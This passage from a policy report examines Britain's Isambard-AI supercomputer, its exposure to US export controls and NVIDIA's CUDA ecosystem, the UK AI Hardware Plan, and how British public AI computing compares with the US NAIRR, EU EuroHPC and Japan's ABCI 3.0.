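The suspension of the models suggests how Washington might make a supercomputer harder to maintain. Under American export law, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside a company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that this could cover foreign employees and contractors who used the suspended models, and even automated systems that passed requests to the models. If officials wrote a similar order for supercomputer support, HPE might be unable to share repair information with its own British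 engineers. This is conjecture, and such an order would hurt two American exporters as well as their customer. But HPE and NVIDIA would have to obey it, whatever they had promised Bristol in their contracts.

Bristol could prepare for that fairly cheaply by keeping a large stock of spare parts and training its own staff to make repairs. These precautions would do more for the existing machine than a new chip supplier would, but would not help Britain buy the next one.

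### Open software and CUDA

The Bristol centre says it has built Isambard-AI in a way that avoids "proprietary vendor lock-in", where leaving a supplier would cost a customer more than staying. The University of Bristol bases this claim on using open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, "wherever possible". The claim is largely true of the software that runs the machine, but much less true of the software that runs on the chips.

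Bristol's staff wrote several of the management tools. Clifton and Conch handle secure logins, and OpenPortal connects the website where users manage their projects to the computers behind it. Other organisations already reuse these tools. Slurm, which queues the jobs, and Kubernetes, which runs services, are open-source programs that run on machines from many manufacturers. A researcher could log in and submit work in much the same way if the chips came from AMD.

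HPE's management system is a partial exception. The 2024 design relied on it, and HPE publishes it under a licence that lets Bristol keep and alter its copy whatever happens to the contract. But HPE wrote it for Cray EX hardware, so it would be little use on a Dell machine. The centre now also uses and contributes to OpenCHAMI, a Linux Foundation project for managing supercomputers, which should make it easier to change manufacturer.

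The chips are a different matter because of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming them. It includes a programming language, compilers that turn programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of fast routines for common calculations. Most AI researchers never write CUDA. They describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that calls NVIDIA's routines for them. PyTorch also has a version for AMD chips, so an ordinary training program may need few changes to run on them, although it may be slow until someone tunes it.

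Moving away from NVIDIA is harder when a team has written its own CUDA routines to get more speed from the hardware. AMD's tools can translate much of this code automatically, but the parts tuned closely to an NVIDIA chip usually need rewriting by hand, and they tend to matter most for speed. If the new machine had the more common x86 processors, users would also have to rebuild software compiled for the superchip's Arm-based processor, which is tedious but seldom difficult.

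McIntosh-Smith and colleagues tested alternatives to CUDA on the first 168 superchips. They ran BabelStream, a small program that measures how fast a chip moves data to and from memory, in CUDA and eight other programming systems, several of which also work on rival chips. All of them ran as expected and reached a high fraction of the top speed. A programmer can therefore avoid CUDA for simple work on an NVIDIA chip without losing much speed. The test did not measure how well the same code would run on an AMD chip, and moving data is far simpler than training a language model. For a larger test, a fluid simulation across almost all the chips then installed, the team used the CUDA version.

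The AIRR could now easily test how portable the work is, because its newer machine in Cambridge uses AMD chips. It could move a dozen projects there from Isambard-AI and record how many weeks of rewriting each one needed.

### Buying from someone else

That Cambridge machine, Zenith, is part of a deliberate effort to buy from several suppliers. Dell built it with AMD chips for £36 million, and it opened in June 2026. Hazell reports that it has roughly six times the performance of its predecessor, Dawn, which had about 1,000 Intel GPUs. With more than one supplier, the government can bargain over prices and is less exposed if NVIDIA runs short of chips or favours bigger customers. Researchers also have a reason to write code that runs on both NVIDIA and AMD chips.

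Buying from Intel, AMD or Dell instead of NVIDIA and HPE does not protect Britain from an American export order, because all five companies are American and the Commerce Department could restrict exports by any of them. Only suppliers outside American control could change that, and the British government is trying to create some at home.

The *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published by the technology department (DSIT) on 8 June 2026, four days before the Anthropic order, sets out £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Most of it is for a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip. Of that sum, £150 million is a state commitment to buy new inference chips early, so that young companies have a customer. Another £250 million will buy further specialised hardware.

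The remaining £350 million must cover the building and a general-purpose core from an "established technology vendor", according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice to possible hosts. If current patterns hold, that vendor will be American. The notice schedules the first phase for early 2028 and the full service for the financial year 2029–30, which is why people usually give the machine's date as 2030.

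The government that followed Starmer's has kept the plan. On 8 December 2026 Narayan, still AI minister, said it had delivered more than £300 million of investment in six months and was going ahead with the supercomputer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). Nearly half of that sum appears to be the advance purchase, which ministers had promised to award in the summer but announced only on 6 December. The contracts, worth £146.8 million, went to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Lumai's processors calculate with light instead of electric current and could use much less energy.

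The business magazine Raconteur had pointed out that the plan did not require the government to buy from British companies, and that several prominent British chip firms have foreign owners. The initial awards partly address the first point, although £250 million of purchases remain to be made.

Fractile illustrates the second. In November 2026 the state's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million that valued the company at over £5 billion. The Cabinet Office said the investment would reduce Britain's dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains". *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026) reports that American investors led the round. Fractile had not yet shipped a product and plans to launch its first chip in 2027, which leaves little room for delay before the supercomputer's first phase. Its valuation rose roughly sevenfold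 in six months, from about $1 billion in May, on the basis of prototypes and a promising design.

American shareholders may one day want to sell the company or move it, as the Cambridge critics fear, though they cannot impose export controls. Manufacturing is a more immediate weakness. DSIT acknowledges that the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few places and that small firms struggle to get access to them. A chip designed in Bristol would probably still be made by TSMC and designed with American software. The US government has previously claimed control over chips made abroad with American tools, including to cut off the Chinese company Huawei.

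British chips would still be worth having, because their designers would answer to British law and a foreign government would need more steps to block the chips than to stop an NVIDIA shipment. But the advance purchase covers only inference chips, so even if all three companies succeed, Britain will still need American hardware to train its own large model.

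## Public AI computing in the United States, the European Union and Japan

Other governments that offer researchers AI computing also rely on American chips, but they provide it in different ways. The United States arranges for researchers to use machines that universities, laboratories and companies already own. The European Union shares the cost of a network of supercomputers among its members. Japan, like Britain, runs one large national machine.

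### Britain's terms

The limit on free AIRR time depends on the applicant. A first-time user can have up to 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and a small firm up to 20,000. Both must use their hours within three months. Larger research partnerships can ask for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The University of Bristol gives the limit for the top tier, which is for national science missions, as one million GPU-hours.

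The first-time grant would run four or five chips for three months, which is enough to test an idea. A million GPU-hours is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for about a week. At 40 per cent utilisation, that allocation would provide 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of what would comfortably produce McIntosh-Smith's "good enough" language model. Training such a model from scratch therefore requires several awards or a separate arrangement.

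Every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Academic research gets roughly three quarters of the computing time on Isambard-AI, so Isambard-AI is mainly a research machine, although ministers hope it will help start-ups.

### The United States: borrowed machines

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 to find researchers time on other organisations' computers. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists 14 federal agencies and 26 companies and non-profit bodies as partners.

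Researchers can submit a proposal of under three pages to the NAIRR Pilot at any time. Reviewers meet roughly monthly, and a committee with a member from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes reducing a request or moving it to different hardware. Applicants hear back within three months, according to Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. They must work in the United States and make their results openly available, and this openness requirement would deter most companies with a product to sell. Applicants who want only government machines can ask the committee to hide their proposal from the corporate partners.

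Companies contribute cloud time, unusual chips, software and credits for their own models to NAIRR. Anthropic and OpenAI take part, so an American academic can use NAIRR to study a frontier model, which time on Isambard-AI would not provide. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) announced a donation of a million hours on H100s, as much as AIRR's largest award. But companies can also stop donating, and in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

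NAIRR's capacity is small. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first machines provided 3.77 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. CSET equated this to about 5,000 H100s, but it is closer to 3,800 of the faster H100s in Isambard-AI. Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close that October, provided seven eighths of the total. By January 2026 the list of machines given by Dahan and colleagues no longer included Summit. The federally supported machines then had 1,360 Hopper chips at five sites, and their older NVIDIA chips would bring the total to roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents. That is about a third of Isambard-AI's capacity, and NAIRR's researchers share those machines with many other users.

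The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot was to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but the NSF is making it permanent. On 1 September the NSF announced an operations centre in San Diego, which will run a single national portal, train users and take over the parts of the pilot worth keeping. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years and says the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all fifty states. The award covers only operations and coordination, not computers, according to GrantExec's summary of the competition, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre's partner in Texas is to lead a separate NSF computing facility, which its director expects to supply NAIRR users with large-scale computing.

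NAIRR's list is a poor guide to the computers that American governments own. It omits the Department of Energy's Aurora, in Illinois, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put at 1.012 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, nearly five times Isambard-AI's speed. Individual states have begun to buy machines too. Utah has a $50 million partnership with HPE, NVIDIA and a family foundation for 264 H200 chips. Atkins and colleagues call it a "Sovereign AI Factory", although an American export ban would not apply to Utah.

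### The European Union: a shared network

Most of Europe's public AI computing comes through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members govern it, and Euronext gives its budget for 2021–2027 as €8.2 billion. EuroHPC usually pays about half the price of a supercomputer, and a group of countries pays the rest. The two sides divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid.

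An AI Factory is one of these supercomputers with a support service for companies. Its staff help start-ups and small firms get their work running, train them, and advise on particular industries. There are 19 AI Factories, plus 13 "Antennas" in countries that want the service without their own machine. Companies can get 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days or up to 50,000 within four. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists the largest awards as 2.4 million GPU-hours, which is more than twice AIRR's limit. Computing time is free for small AI firms.

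The European scheme is more focused on industry than Britain's on paper, but the two may differ little in practice. The access policy summarised by the ADR Association (2025) reserves no more than 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of time for industrial innovation, close to the quarter that companies get on Isambard-AI. Businesses may get a larger share of time on newer machines.

The largest European machine is JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich. It has about 6,000 nodes, each with four GH200 superchips, according to slides published by the Regione Emilia-Romagna. Isambard-AI uses the same superchip. JUPITER's chip count is equivalent to 24,000 H100s, while its advertised 80 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic implies about 20,000. By either estimate, it is roughly four times the size of Isambard-AI. If it ran nothing else, JUPITER could perform 10²⁶ operations in four or five months, compared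 with eighteen months for Isambard-AI.

On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC awarded Bull, a French state-owned manufacturer, a €387.8 million contract for another supercomputer, LUMI-AI, in northern Finland. The price includes maintenance, and six countries will share the cost with EuroHPC. EuroHPC JU (2026) promises ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI and intends the new machine primarily for start-ups and small firms. It should open in the second half of 2027. Marchandon reports in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* that officials say demand already exceeds what they can offer.

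The AI Gigafactories are the EU's attempt to build something closer to a frontier cluster. Private and public partners would build and run up to seven, and EuroHPC and 18 member states would buy computing time on them. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). If JUPITER is the benchmark, the minimum is 72,000 to 96,000 chips. Since newer chips each count as more than one H100, a single Gigafactory could exceed the 106,000 H100-equivalents that Britain plans for all of AIRR in 2030.

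So far the Gigafactories exist only as a call for bids. The Commission hopes for more than €30 billion, two thirds of it private, but only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened in July (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that officials had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline means little. The later delays are more significant. One category of bids now closes on 4 February 2027 because governments need longer to get the money through their national budgets. The other closes on 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026),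 which says the Commission still expects to choose winners early in 2027 and start building that year.

Britain has a limited part in EuroHPC, which for now gives British firms more advice than computing time. It joined in May 2024 through its association with the EU's research programme, according to techUK, a trade body. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* include Britain among the countries whose users can apply for the EU's share of time on machines acquired before 2020, which excludes JUPITER and LUMI-AI. Britain also has an Antenna, run from Edinburgh, that offers training, consultancy and a route to European machines. The British government is paying £2.5 million of the project's €10 million cost, according to the University of Edinburgh's *€10m project to accelerate AI use in UK*. The Antenna's partner is the AI Factory in Stuttgart, whose new supercomputer was still in procurement in January 2026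 (EuroHPC JU (2026)).

### Japan: Isambard-AI's near twin

Japan's ABCI 3.0 is the closest match to Isambard-AI in these programmes. AIST, a national research institute, runs it at Kashiwa, near Tokyo. Takano, Takizawa and colleagues (2024), in *ABCI 3.0*, describe 766 HPE servers with eight NVIDIA H200 chips each, or 6,128 in all, and AIST gave the same figures in late 2025. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100 H100-equivalents, an eighth more than Isambard-AI. It opened in January 2025, six months before Isambard-AI, and its power supply, at 6 megawatts, is also modest.

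Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 differ in ways that H100-equivalents do not measure. Each H200 in ABCI 3.0 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, against 96 in a typical GH200, which helps most with running large trained models. ABCI 3.0 also has conventional Intel processors, so its users do not have to rebuild software for Arm. Yet Isambard-AI is well ahead on the TOP500's test, at 216.5 petaflops to 145.1 (*State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026)), which is another reason not to judge AI machines by that ranking.

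Japanese groups had already built language models on the earlier versions of ABCI. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, made PLaMo. AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo made Swallow, which adapts Meta's Llama models to Japanese. Based on the speeds that Takano and colleagues give, the earlier system had about 860 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth as many as Isambard-AI. These models are some of the best evidence for McIntosh-Smith's view that a middling machine can produce a useful national model, though a model that was useful in 2024 would face stiffer competition now.

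Unlike the other three programmes, ABCI charges its users. Its *Development Acceleration Use* offers a discount to projects that suit the machine's public purpose, and its operators give priority to public research bodies, universities and start-ups. In October 2025 they stopped taking applications for the rest of the financial year because requests were at risk of exceeding the time available (ABCI (2025)). This is better evidence of demand than AIRR's queues, because it suggests that people want public AI computing even when they have to pay something for it.

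AIST has since made room for larger jobs on ABCI. Takano and colleagues wrote that commercial clouds in Japan could now serve ordinary users, so ABCI could concentrate on harder national work such as "sovereign AI". A programme for frontier models, announced in January 2026, requires each team to take at least 32 servers, or 256 GPUs (ABCI, 2026). A team that kept this minimum allocation from July to the following March would use about 1.7 million GPU-hours, well above AIRR's top tier.

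ABCI also shows that export controls can apply to a machine's users as well as its parts. In April 2026 its operators were refusing "for the time being" to add users to existing projects if they were classed as non-residents of Japan or fell into one other restricted category (ABCI (2026)). They also review every continuing project each year under Japan's own export rules (ABCI (2026)). ABCI 3.0 was still the current system in April 2026.

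### How the four compare

| | AIRR: Isambard-AI (UK) | NAIRR (US) | EuroHPC AI Factories (EU) | ABCI 3.0 (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | British public sector; the University of Bristol runs it | Universities, federal laboratories and donor companies | EuroHPC and its partner countries; national centres run the machines | AIST |
| Main suppliers | HPE and NVIDIA | Many, with mostly NVIDIA chips | Bull for JUPITER and LUMI-AI; NVIDIA and AMD chips | HPE and NVIDIA |
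| Size in H100-equivalents | 5,448 (since July 2025) | About 1,800, shared with other users (January 2026) | 20,000–24,000 in JUPITER alone (June 2026) | About 6,100 (since January 2025) |
| Cost | £225 million to buy | $35 million over five years, for coordination only (September 2026) | €387.8 million for LUMI-AI, with maintenance (August 2026) | None given in the system paper |
| Who may use it | UK researchers, firms and public bodies | US-based researchers and teachers; some companies | Researchers and firms in participating countries | Public bodies, universities and companies |
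| Terms | Free; work must benefit the UK | Free; results must be open | Free for researchers and small AI firms | Paid, with discounts; export-control review |
| Main purpose | Research, with about a quarter of time for companies | Research and teaching | Research, with growing emphasis on start-ups | Research and AI development, including start-ups |

Among these public programmes, only JUPITER is much larger than Isambard-AI, which is about the size of Japan's machine and three times the size of everything NAIRR can lend from federal sites. Britain compares better still per person, with about 79 H100-equivalents per million people, against 50 in Japan and 5 from NAIRR. JUPITER alone gives the EU about 50, and the other EuroHPC machines might bring the EU level with Britain. The Economist's "rounding error" refers to Britain's capacity relative to that of American companies, and all the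 other programmes are also tiny by that standard.

Britain's position will probably slip in 2027. LUMI-AI and a second large European machine, Alice Recoque, should both open that year, whereas Britain's next two big machines are due in early 2028 at the earliest.

The figures can't show which programme gives the best value. The British price is for a whole machine, the American one is for staff and software, and the Finnish one includes years of maintenance. Peak speed doesn't measure how much of a machine's time goes to AI; JUPITER, for instance, serves climate scientists and engineers running simulations. The programmes also count users differently. Bristol reports close to 4,000 users in a year, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* lists about 3,000 for ABCI since 2018, and NAIRR counts teams, any of which may have dozens of members.

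### Has anyone escaped NVIDIA?

Some European machines avoid NVIDIA, but only by using chips from AMD, another American company. LUMI-AI's chips will all come from AMD, and so will those in Alice Recoque, a €554 million project in France (Tech Edition's *AMD and Eviden to build France's first exascale supercomputer*). Other AI Factories are still buying from NVIDIA. Sweden has ordered 400 of NVIDIA's newer chips, and in June 2026 IT-Online reported orders for Barcelona and Bavaria as well. To secure supplies for the Gigafactories, the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, according to a Commission text republished by CDE Almería.

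American researchers have the widest choice of AI chips. NAIRR's list includes chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Intel, mostly in small test systems. It also includes chips from Graphcore, a Bristol company that SoftBank bought in 2024. Researchers can apply to use the Graphcore chips at a laboratory in Illinois.

Europe has gone further than Britain in using its own manufacturer to assemble its computers. Bull, which builds LUMI-AI, answers to French law, whereas HPE would have to obey an American order to stop servicing a machine. LUMI-AI's Finnish operators would still need AMD for new chips and software updates, but they could expect Bull to keep maintaining the computer. Britain has no equivalent company, and its £1.1 billion hardware plan is mostly about chips.

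### One machine, a broker or a network

The main advantage of a single national machine is that one team can use a lot of it at once. The largest group of Hopper chips on NAIRR's list is the 608 at the Texas centre. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about sixteen months on those chips, compared with 54 days on the whole of Isambard-AI. NAIRR can't close that gap by adding sites, because chips in different cities are too far apart to train a model together efficiently by ordinary methods.

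A broker also costs little, can add a new kind of chip without replacing a whole machine, and can offer commercial models alongside computing. But it gives up control over the supply. The NSF could not make NVIDIA, Amazon or Google continue their cloud offers, and NAIRR lost most of its estimated capacity when Summit closed. A British NAIRR would be in an even weaker position, because the companies with the most to donate are American. It would amount to what Turobov calls "rented access", even though the access would be free.

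The European network can afford a flagship that few of its members would buy alone, and a fault at one site leaves the others running. But it also spreads money thinly. Sweden's 400 chips cost about €30 million and will suit many start-ups, but they are too few to train a large model quickly. Shared decisions also take time. EuroHPC chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024, sought bids in May 2025, signed the contract fifteen months later and expects users in late 2027. Britain took just under two years from the first telephone call to Bristol to a finished machine.

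Britain could combine some of these advantages by keeping Isambard-AI and seeking fuller access to JUPITER and its successors for the few projects that need a larger machine. In return, it could offer European researchers time on Isambard-AI. This would cost far less than building a British equivalent of JUPITER. But the EU would decide how much time Britain got, and a team in the middle of a long training run would need a firmer guarantee of access than the current Antenna provides.
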